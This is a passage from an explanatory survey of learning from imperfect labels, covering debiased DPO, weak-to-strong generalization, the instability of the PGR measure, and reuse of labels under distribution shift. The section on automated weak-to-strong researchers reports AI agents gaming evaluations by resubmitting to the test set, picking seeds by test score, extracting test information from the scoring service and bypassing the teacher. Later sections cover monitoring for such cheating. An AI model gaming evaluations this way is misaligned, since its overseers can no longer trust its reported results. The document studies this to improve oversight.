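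Models supplied the target labels in place of people. A classifier that scores how positive a text is labeled the sentiment data, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled the summaries and dialogue. GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training, also evaluated the results for summaries and dialogue. The figures are win rates against the starting model for sentiment and against reference answers for the other two tasks.

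| Task and evaluator | Mixed labels | Debiased DPO | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, classifier | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Haiku | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Haiku | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

Debiasing closed 29 to 55% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on a full set of target labels. The dialogue gains are uncertain because each figure has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, which doesn't include variation between training runs. Reweighting for the source of the answers added only about half a point on summaries. The main comparisons also lack a model trained on just the 20% of target labels, so they don't show whether the AI labels added anything.

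A second method in the same paper drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as the evaluator, but lowered it slightly with GPT. Adding a term based only on the target labels gave better results with both evaluators, 75.8% with Haiku and 72.2% with GPT. But the extra term also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the reference model.

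Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, used real human labels, though for models that generate images. They had 1,250 pairs of images with human labels and 3,750 labelled by Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads images and text. Their loss has the same structure, and they show that it amounts to changing the labels. An image pair without a human label keeps the AI label *ẑ*, and a pair with one gets

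$$\hat z + \frac{n+N}{n}\,(z-\hat z)$$

If people label a quarter of the pairs, the multiplier is 4. When the AI labels a pair 0 and a person labels it 1, training uses a label of 4. This isn't a valid probability, but it makes up for about three similar pairs where the AI made the same mistake and nobody corrected it.

They did include a model trained on the human labels alone. On PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 21.76 with just the 1,250 human labels, 21.71 with the AI labels mixed in, 21.91 with debiasing and 21.88 with human labels on all 5,000 pairs. The AI labels slightly lowered the score until the researchers corrected them. The gains were smaller on a second dataset, where the AI labels already matched the human ones about 93% of the time, compared with 83% on the first.

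People also saw a modest difference. In a blind test, about 20 raters preferred the debiased model's images to the mixed-label model's for visual quality in 57.3% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and overall in 54.1%. They also preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the debiased one overall, in 54.0%, so the 1,250 human labels did not fully replace the larger set.

Pham and colleagues then varied the labeller. Debiasing helped most when errors were systematic, such as a preference for animated over realistic images, and least when the image model being trained supplied the AI labels itself. The correction works only if the labeller has not learned from the human labels used to check it. If it has memorized them, its measured error will be close to zero, however often it is wrong on other pairs.

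## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Correcting a judge with human labels works only if people can tell which answer is right. They may not be able to for a million-line program, or for other work by a model that is better at the task than they are. Developers would then have to train a strong model on labels from a weaker labeller, and the model might learn the labeller's mistakes instead of the task.

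### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by putting a small model in the place of the human. The experiment has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model, the teacher, on gold labels, and have it label new examples.
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels. Its score is the ceiling, the best result one could expect from the student.

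The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 50%. The PGR is 0% if the student scores the same as its teacher, and 100% if training on the teacher's labels works as well as training on gold labels.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their teachers, but the margin varied widely.

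| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or ethics | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, and often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and sometimes above 40% when teacher and student are close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% |

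The last result matters most for alignment, because predicting preferences is what a reward model does.

Burns and colleagues improved results with a different method for each task. On the language tasks, they added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%, though it slightly hurt small students. On chess, they improved results by training a chain of models of increasing size, each on labels from the one before. On the preference task, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without any preference labels, which raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points. Combining this with stopping training at the best point brought the PGR to 30 to 40%, but finding that point required gold labels,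 which a developer in this position would not have.

The real problem may be harder than the experiment in two ways. The students' pretraining data probably included human discussions of many of these tasks, but nobody has written explanations of how to do tasks that people can't do. A model trained on human text may also imitate human errors more easily than those of a small language model.

### Why a student can outperform its teacher

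A pretrained student has already learned a lot about language, so the labels mainly have to specify the task. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how this lets a student correct wrong labels, using the example of a crude teacher. The teacher labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise abstains. It will mislabel a glowing review that calls the villain horrible and never uses the word "incredible".

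The student is a linear classifier that takes as input a pretrained model's representation of the text, in which reviews with similar meanings lie close together. If it copied the wrong label for this review, it would tend to get similar reviews wrong too, including many that the teacher labelled correctly. Its training loss is therefore lower if it follows the general pattern and ignores the exception. A student that only counts words can copy the teacher perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", so it learns nothing else.

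Suppose the teacher mislabels a share α of the reviews in one class, and the student disagrees with the teacher on a share *d*. The student's error rate can't be higher than *d* + α. Lang and colleagues prove a lower limit for a student that labels each review the same way as its paraphrases. Under some further conditions,

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; d + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

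where *c* measures how closely the wrongly labelled reviews are connected to the correctly labelled ones. If *c* is 0.8, for instance, the paraphrases of any large group containing half of the correctly labelled reviews must include at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones. The table gives the results on real reviews, with limits from a tighter version of the formula.

| True class | Teacher's error | *c* | Limit on student's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
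|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews, but did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones, where the connection was weaker. Its training data included none of the reviews on which the teacher had abstained, but the student still learned to label them, with error rates of 16% and 29%.

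Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out how large the improvement is when the labels are numbers. Let *E* be a model's mean squared error against the truth. Let the misfit *M* be the mean squared difference between the predictions of the student and the teacher. Under certain conditions,

$$E_{\text{student}} \;\le\; E_{\text{teacher}} - M$$

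A teacher with an error of 5 and a misfit of 2 would give a student with an error of at most 3. To see why, suppose the true relationship is a straight line and the teacher's predictions scatter around it. A student that can learn only straight lines will recover the line and discard the scatter, which accounts for both the misfit between student and teacher and the student's improvement over the teacher.

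The proof is geometric. Of all the functions the student can learn, training picks the one closest to the teacher's predictions. If the truth is also among those functions, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from teacher to student plus the squared distance from student to truth.

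The argument requires three conditions. The student must be able to at least approximate the truth. Any weighted average of two functions it can learn must also be learnable, which is the case when developers train only its last linear layer. And the student must find the best available fit to the teacher's labels, using enough data. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, with KL divergence as the measure of misfit.

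In plain terms, both theories require that the true pattern is easy for the student to learn and the teacher's mistakes are hard.

### When the student copies the mistakes

If the teacher's line has the wrong slope, a student that learns straight lines will copy it exactly. The misfit is then zero, so the student does not improve on the teacher. A student would probably also copy a judge's preference for long answers, since length is easy to detect. This could help explain the poor results on ChatGPT preferences, but Burns and colleagues leave the cause open.

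Disagreement with the teacher is not proof of improvement either. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, give a limit that needs none of the three conditions:

$$E_{\text{student}} \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{E_{\text{teacher}}} + \sqrt{M}\right)^2$$

With a teacher error of 5 and a misfit of 2, this bound allows a student error as high as 13.3. A student that differs from its teacher may have corrected the teacher's mistakes or made new ones.

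More training can also make the student worse. With unlimited data, a flexible enough student would imitate the teacher perfectly and its PGR would fall to 0. Burns and colleagues saw the start of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. Its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have added about 5 points of PGR on preferences and 15 on the language tasks. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training too long on weak labels, on theoretical grounds. It derives limits on the student's accuracy that depend on the teacher's accuracy and calibration (how well its stated probabilities match how often it is right).

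More encouragingly, Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied the teacher's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to memorize them.

Osooli and colleagues studied a different failure, in which the student is confidently wrong about a comparison on which the teacher was unsure. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't involve intent to deceive. With a threshold of 0.1, it is the share of the student's errors in which the student gives the better answer less than a 40% chance and the teacher gives it between 40% and 60%. Across four training pipelines and two preference datasets, the best warning sign they found was high variance in the student's confidence scores. Part of this link may be arithmetic, because widely spread scores include more values near 0 and 1.

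### Learning when to trust the teacher

Developers can try to train the student on only the teacher's more reliable labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small neural network to estimate the chance that a label is correct. The network's input is the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. They train the network on a dataset with gold labels, and in most of the experiments they use it to score the teacher's labels on a different dataset. They then train the student on only the highest-scoring labels.

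The table shows some of the accuracies in per cent. Each trained student saw the same number of examples.

| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher | Untrained student | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
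| Competition maths | Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 28.5 | 0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

On general knowledge, trusted labels were statistically as good as gold labels in five of eight teacher–student pairs and better in one. On chess, they were better in four of eight pairs, all with Qwen students, but the larger OLMo students performed far worse than those trained on gold labels.

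Labels with mistakes in them can beat gold labels. To find out why, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the chess puzzles that the network had selected and replaced the teacher's moves with the dataset's answers. The largest Qwen student then scored 43.6%, close to the 44.1% it reached with the teacher's own moves, so most of the advantage over ordinary gold training came from the choice of puzzles. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but difficulty alone doesn't explain the result, since equally easy puzzles with unfiltered labels gave only 35.9%. About 5% of the selected moves counted as mistakes because they differed from the dataset's answer, but a chess engine often rated them higher than that answer.

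A student model that performs well can then label training data for a larger model. When each Qwen model was trained on filtered labels from the next smaller one, the 14B model reached 48.2% on chess.

The method still needs gold labels from a similar task. A network trained on one multiple-choice test worked on others, but its estimates got worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

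### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

Given several teachers, the obvious choice is the most accurate one. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show why this can be a mistake. They divide a teacher's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. A linear student that fits the labels as closely as possible copies the first part and drops the second:

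$$E_{\text{student}} = A + (\text{the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent})$$

Here *A* is the error the student would have after training on gold labels. In the straight-line example, a teacher with the right slope and a large wobble is more useful than one with a slightly wrong slope and no wobble, even if the second is more accurate.

Li and Cai give an example in which the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These figures would result if *A* were 2 and the teacher's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it drops the large part and 2 + 4 = 6 if it drops the small part. In the second case, it would be better to use the teacher directly.

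No amount of unlabelled data can show whether a student is more accurate than its teacher. Li and Cai construct two cases with the same inputs, teacher predictions and student predictions, but different true labels. The student's error is 1 higher than its teacher's in the first case and 3 lower in the second. Charikar and colleagues suggest choosing the teacher with the smallest *E*_teacher − *M*, but calculating *E*_teacher also requires gold labels.

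A few gold labels may be enough to weight the teachers well. With *m* teachers and *n* gold labels, the expected loss from weighting them imperfectly is at most proportional to (*m* − 1)/*n*, however large the student is. Weighting five teachers would take about four times as many gold labels as weighting two.

These results cover linear students and squared error, and all the experiments used synthetic data. In one experiment, the rank correlation between a teacher's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the teacher's errors were unstructured and 0.34 when they were structured. It is still unclear how often this matters for language models, though Li and Cai cite evidence from Goel and colleagues that their gains depend on how well teacher and student complement each other as well as on accuracy.

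### Why PGR is an unstable measure

Performance gap recovered (PGR) divides the student's gain over its teacher by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, so it becomes erratic when that gap is small. If the teacher scores 70%, the ceiling 70.5% and the student 72%, the PGR is 2/0.5, or 400%. The student is 2 points better than its teacher and 1.5 points better than a model trained on gold labels, which could easily be chance.

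Sampling error makes this worse. Suppose the teacher, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80%, and researchers test each on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The true PGR is 50%, but the estimate has a standard error of about 17 points. If the ceiling were 72%, the gap between teacher and ceiling would be 2 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. The measured gap could easily be near zero or negative, and a negative gap would reverse the sign of the PGR. Testing all three models on the same questions reduces the error but doesn't remove the problem. An average of PGRs over many tasks can depend mostly on the task with the smallest gap, so the median, which Burns and colleagues report, is safer.

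A high PGR can also give the labels credit for what the student already knew. In the first row of the table above, the student trained on unfiltered labels has a PGR of 83%, which looks excellent. But the untrained student would have a PGR of 81%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a different ratio that replaces the teacher's score with the untrained student's:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{gold-trained student} - \text{untrained student}}$$

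By this measure, the unfiltered labels recovered only 12% of the benefit of gold labels, and the trusted ones recovered 96%. This ratio is also unstable when its denominator is small. Readers need the underlying scores, including the untrained student's, to interpret either ratio.

### AI agents that search for better methods

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an attempt by Wen, Qiu and colleagues to automate research on this problem. They used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student. They built three tasks, each with two test sets, one similar to the training data and one deliberately different.

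| Task | Training data and similar test | Different test |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better chat answer | HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 |
| Decide whether a maths solution is right | DAPO-Math-17K | AIME 2024 and 2025 |
| Decide whether a program is right | Easier problems from TACO | Harder problems from TACO |

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the chat task and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same task for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared results and code, without a fixed workflow. Each started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar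 ideas and reached almost three times the human result.

Many of the agents' methods decide how far to trust each label by comparing it with the student's own predictions. One prompts the untrained student to compare the two answers several times, with different wording and in both orders. It then estimates the teacher's error rate on each kind of example, and combines the teacher's label with the student's comparisons to get a probability that the first answer is better. The student trains on these probabilities, and the method repeats the estimate twice with the improved student. This method is close to Dawid and Skene's, with the student as a second labeller, and it reached a PGR of 0.78. A simpler method, which trains first on the half of the labels with the highest teacher confidence and then adds the rest, reached 0.68.

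The researchers next applied the two best methods to the other tasks, retuning the settings but not changing the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human-tuned result. The second-best had a PGR of 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the untrained student's predictions, which were much less accurate on code.

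Finally, Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which chat answers people find helpful. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had reached 0.78. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They think the main problem was that the untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct the labels, perhaps because their way of eliciting those preferences was too simple. This was only one trial of one method, so the approach may still work at this scale, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

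### Choosing the best of many runs

The PGR of 0.97 is also probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring on the test set an unlimited number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned the test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

Suppose a researcher trains the same model 20 times, changing only the random seed, which controls things like the order of the training examples. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean PGR of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10, the best run would score about 0.79, although the method hasn't improved.

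Part of that 0.19 may be a real difference between the trained models, since some seeds produce better ones. Testing the chosen model on new data would remove the part due to luck on the test questions but not the real difference. Neither part belongs in a claim about the method, because someone who uses it with a new seed should expect 0.60.

Some agents used test scores to select models. In an extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, picked the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Agents also extracted information about the test set from the scoring service. Limiting submissions stopped such behavior only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

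Other shortcuts bypassed the teacher entirely. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On the code task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. These shortcuts also succeeded on the supposedly different test sets, because the same patterns held there. Anthropic disqualified the entries that used them, and the researchers had kept the main search on the chat task because it was harder to game. The agents developed their best method on chat data, so its results on maths and code are better evidence for it than the 0.97.

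Human researchers face the same temptation. Burns and colleagues checked their results against gold labels many times while developing their methods. As a safeguard, they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks throughout the project.

### The August follow-up and its hidden tests

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader problem and much less access to the tests than in the April experiment. Anthropic presents the work as building on that experiment, but the new study has no weak teacher. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

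For each behavior, the agents tried to improve the model's scores on several public benchmarks. They submitted trained models instead of predictions, never saw the test examples, and received only overall scores. Another benchmark was hidden from them. On all ten behaviors, the method that scored best on the public benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one.

The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it could no longer serve as a final test. For the final test they used Petri, which they had not used to select any method. Petri is an automated audit in which an auditor model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge model scores the worst behavior. Models trained with the chosen methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every behavior and conversation length, and the methods also improved scores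 when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This is stronger evidence than the April scores, but the audit scores are also proxy labels, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge.

A monitor checked for cheating and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had trained the same model again, hoping to get a higher score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three for its behavior, but none of the flagged methods was the one reported.

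Even without cheating, the highest score overstates how good a method is. The best agent method beat the best idea from experienced human researchers on all seven behaviors for which people had proposed ideas. But Chen and colleagues note that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If all the methods were equally good, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean. People supplied only 30 ideas, about four per behavior, and the best of four would score only about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean. The human researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results.

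The check for side effects was fairly weak. A method failed only if the trained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions, and each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so a drop of about 10 points could go undetected. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten final models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for data to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit of all ten behaviors, compared with 72% for the released model. But here Sonnet 5 was optimizing the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent test.

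## Using labels on data they were not collected for

Most weak-to-strong experiments test the student on data similar to what its teacher labelled. But a company that has paid for a million comparisons will want to reuse them for its next model. By then, users may be asking different things, a newer model will be writing the answers, and the company may have changed its criteria for a good answer. Optimizing hard against the labels causes further shifts, but these arise even without it.

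### Two ways for accuracy to fall

Suppose a judge labels 95% of easy items and 65% of hard items correctly, and 80% of the items used to check it were easy. Its accuracy on those items is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 65% = 89%. If it is then used on a set where only 30% of the items are easy, its accuracy falls to 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 65% = 74%, even though its accuracy on each kind of item hasn't changed.

Suppose the easy share stays at 80%, but a new model writes more persuasive wrong answers, so the judge is right about only 80% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%, which is also 74%.

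In the first case, developers can predict the fall from their old labels by weighting each group by its new proportion. In the second, the old labels still predict 89%, and developers need new gold labels to find the problem. A hundred in each group would usually be enough, because the standard errors would be 4 and 5 points and both drops are 15 points. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to test whether the same features predict the proxy label in both settings. In their gene-silencing data, this check would have warned of the failed transfer to day 7.

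The share of good answers can also differ between the calibration set and the data being evaluated, which causes larger errors in some corrections than in others. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested two corrections on a set in which about 51% of the true labels were positive, while varying that share in the calibration set. One, based on sensitivity and specificity, was off by less than 0.7 points on average. The other, which converts each judge score into an expected gold label, was off by about 14 points when 30% or 70% of the calibration labels were positive.

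The second correction fails because label shift changes the chance that an accepted answer is good, even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If either changes, neither correction works.

### New prompts and newer models

Models can perform worse when their training prompts differ from the prompts they are tested on. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on one population of user prompts with models trained on prompts like those in the test. Across three kinds of natural shift, the mismatched models lost 73% of head-to-head comparisons on average.

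A judge trained on older models' answers may also miss the mistakes that newer models make. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with competition maths problems. The older models solved 17 to 26% of the problems and the newer ones 42 to 50%. Each test pair held one right and one wrong answer from the same model. Judges saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if they chose the right answer both times. The researchers trained three open models as judges, each in three ways. The table gives averages over the nine trained judges, except in the second row, which covers the three models before training.

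| Comparison | Average change in accuracy (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained on old answers: new answers instead of old | −3.6 | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Untrained judge: new answers instead of old | −3.5 | −4.7 to −2.7 |
| New answers: judge trained on new answers instead of old | +4.1 | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Old answers: judge trained on new answers instead of old | −1.1 | −3.3 to +2.1 |

The trained judges lost 3.6 points on newer answers, but the untrained ones lost almost as much. Much of the drop therefore probably comes from newer models' mistakes being harder to spot, rather than from outdated training. The untrained judges are only a rough control, though, since they got just 28 to 41% of pairs right. The third row is better evidence that judges become outdated, because both judges in that comparison grade the same answers. Newer training data also slightly lowered accuracy on old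 answers, so they are not always better.

Unfamiliar questions reduced the trained judges' accuracy more than unfamiliar models did. On average, they were 4.9 points less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training. Untrained judges did about equally well on both sets, so the gap comes from the training, not from harder questions. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points from old answers to new ones, a smaller drop than in maths.

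Singh and colleagues also tried training the old judges a little further on new answers, which takes less compute than training from scratch. They conclude that this removes most of the advantage of training from scratch, but their accuracy figures don't support that. On new answers, the three updated judges gained 3.3, 0.0 and 0.7 points, while judges trained from scratch gained 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. The updated judges' accuracy gap between old and new answers did narrow, but for two of the three this was mostly because their accuracy on old answers fell.

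### Datasets with different rules

Labels also depend on what the labeller was told to reward. For example, Anthropic's early crowdworkers favored evasive replies. Those replies became the wrong choice once the company wanted replies that explained why a request was objectionable, even though the prompts and answers had not changed.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well weak-to-strong reward models carry over between six datasets of this kind, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness.

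| Dataset | Basis of the preference | Average prompt (tokens) | Average preferred answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | A person's choice between two answers | 162 | 56 |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several people | 565 | 389 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's scores for several qualities | 182 | 275 |
| Anthropic Harmless | A person's choice between two answers | 149 | 38 |
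| PKU-SafeRLHF | Which answer is safer | 61 | 82 |
| RAIL | Several responsible-AI criteria | 137 | 47 |

For each dataset, the researchers trained a small teacher on half of the training data with its original labels, which count as gold here even when GPT-4 supplied them. The teacher then labelled the other half for a larger student. One teacher–student pair came from the Llama family (1 and 8 billion parameters) and the other from Qwen (1.7 and 8 billion). They tested each student on its own dataset and on the other two in the same category, which gives 24 transfers.

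Their measures compare the student's accuracy with its teacher's. Raw gain is the difference on the training dataset, and out-of-distribution gain is the difference on another dataset. The net transfer score starts from the out-of-distribution gain and subtracts any loss on the training dataset:

$$\text{net transfer} = \text{gain elsewhere} - \max(0,\ \text{loss at home})$$

One Llama student trained with SEAM gained 10.0 points on other datasets but lost 15.7 on its home dataset, so it scored −5.7. SEAM is a method in which the strong model writes reasons and the weak model uses them to choose the label.

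Other students improved on the kind of data their labels were collected for but got worse on other data. In the table below, "Confidence" is the method from Burns and colleagues that rewards a student for making confident predictions.

| Student and method | Trained on | Gain at home | Tested on | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | +3.4 | Anthropic Harmless | −8.5 |
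| Qwen, confidence | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.2 | Anthropic Harmless | −0.4 |
| Llama, confidence | Anthropic Harmless | +3.3 | RAIL | −0.3 |
| Qwen, anchoring | HelpSteer3 | +0.3 | Anthropic Helpful | −2.6 |

The losses of 0.3 and 0.4 points are within the variation between training runs. The student in the second row had a PGR of 1,538%, because its teacher was only 0.08 points below the ceiling.

With ordinary weak-to-strong training, the student's advantage over its teacher usually carried over to other datasets. The student matched or beat its teacher in 23 of the 24 transfers, and its average gain was 2.4 points on other datasets, compared with 1.2 on the dataset it was trained on. But student and teacher can both do badly on an unfamiliar dataset. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 was right 75.7% of the time on that dataset but only 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful. Its teacher scored 53.0%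 on Anthropic Helpful, and guessing would give 50%.

Better labels would have removed only part of the student's 18.2-point shortfall. The same 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful after training on HelpSteer3's gold labels, and 72.6% after training on Anthropic Helpful's own. So 6.6 points of the shortfall came from the weak labels and 11.7 from training on a different dataset. Averaged over all transfers, the shortfall was 6.4 points, with 1.2 from weak labels and 5.2 from the change of dataset.

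Prompts, answers and rules all differ between these datasets, and Le and colleagues did not vary them separately, so the study can't show which difference matters most.

### What anchoring fixed

Le and colleagues suspected that training on one dataset replaces generally useful features inside the student with features specific to that dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, penalizes the student for moving its internal activations *h* away from those of a frozen copy of the pretrained model:

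$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{weak}} + \lambda\,\lVert h_{\text{student}} - h_{\text{pretrained}}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual loss on the teacher's labels. The second, weighted by λ, is an average over the tokens of both answers, normally at the model's last layer. Anchoring added about 14% to the training time.

Anchoring was best or tied for best among four methods in 41 of 60 comparisons. It cut the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.4 points to 5.5, and the part due to weak labels from 1.2 to 0.2. The Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 improved from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful, slightly above the model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels. In a more practical test, reward models picked the best of four answers from UltraFeedback, and anchoring raised their success rate by 2.2 points on average.

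Any restraint on training may provide part of anchoring's benefit. With the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, stopping early also helped on both other datasets, though less than anchoring did. Penalizing changes to the model's parameters instead of its activations worked better than anchoring when tested on UltraFeedback but worse on Anthropic Helpful. Stronger anchoring kept the activations closer to the original but generally lowered accuracy. The weakest of the three strengths worked best, so an even weaker one might have worked better.

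Anchoring failed when the Qwen student moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful. The anchored student scored 56.8%, while its teacher and the ordinary student both scored 59.4%. Changing the anchoring strength or layer did not raise its score to the teacher's. The model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels scored only 58.4%, so better labels from the same dataset would not have helped much either.

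### Labels that describe the model being trained

Some labels record facts about a model's behavior, and training on them can change that behavior. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about itself in a separate role, so that people could ask whether it had lied or cheated. Half of the roughly 50,000 training labels were predictions about a reply the model had yet to write, such as its opening phrase. The other half, the oversight labels, were explanations of a finished reply that the model had written under a hidden instruction, for example to sound like a disappointed museum educator. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels from the original model's replies.

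After training, the researchers sampled five new replies to each of 120 training prompts. Only 70% of the prediction labels and 34% of the oversight labels still applied to the new replies. The median reply length also fell, from 178 words to 140 on prompts with prediction labels and from 462 to 314 on prompts with oversight labels. Both changes happened even though the researchers had regularly trained the model to match its original outputs on another set of prompts.

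Some of the mismatch may be ordinary variation between replies. Even if the model is unchanged, an explanation of one reply may not fit another reply to the same prompt. More of the predictions may have survived because Haiku based them on five sampled replies, so they describe typical behavior.

The outdated labels appeared to do little harm. In tests of detecting misbehavior such as lying and cheating, the trained role had an average AUC of 0.907 on the original model's transcripts and 0.899 on the retrained model's. The researchers suggest labelling fresh replies from the current model during training, but did not test this.

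A judge that reads each new reply doesn't rely on outdated descriptions, and its errors can stay stable as the model changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a judge's rewards on 25,600 answers that Qwen3-1.7B produced in each training run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps.

### Importance weighting

If only the mix of items has changed, developers can reuse old labels by giving each one a weight. The weight is the density ratio, which is how many times more common an item *x* with answer *y* is in the new data than in the old:

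$$w(x,y) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x,y)}{P_{\text{old}}(x,y)}$$

In the first example, easy items get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and hard ones 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The weighted accuracy on the old data is then 74%, which is the correct accuracy for the new mix.

Weighting makes the estimate noisier, because it relies heavily on a few items. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

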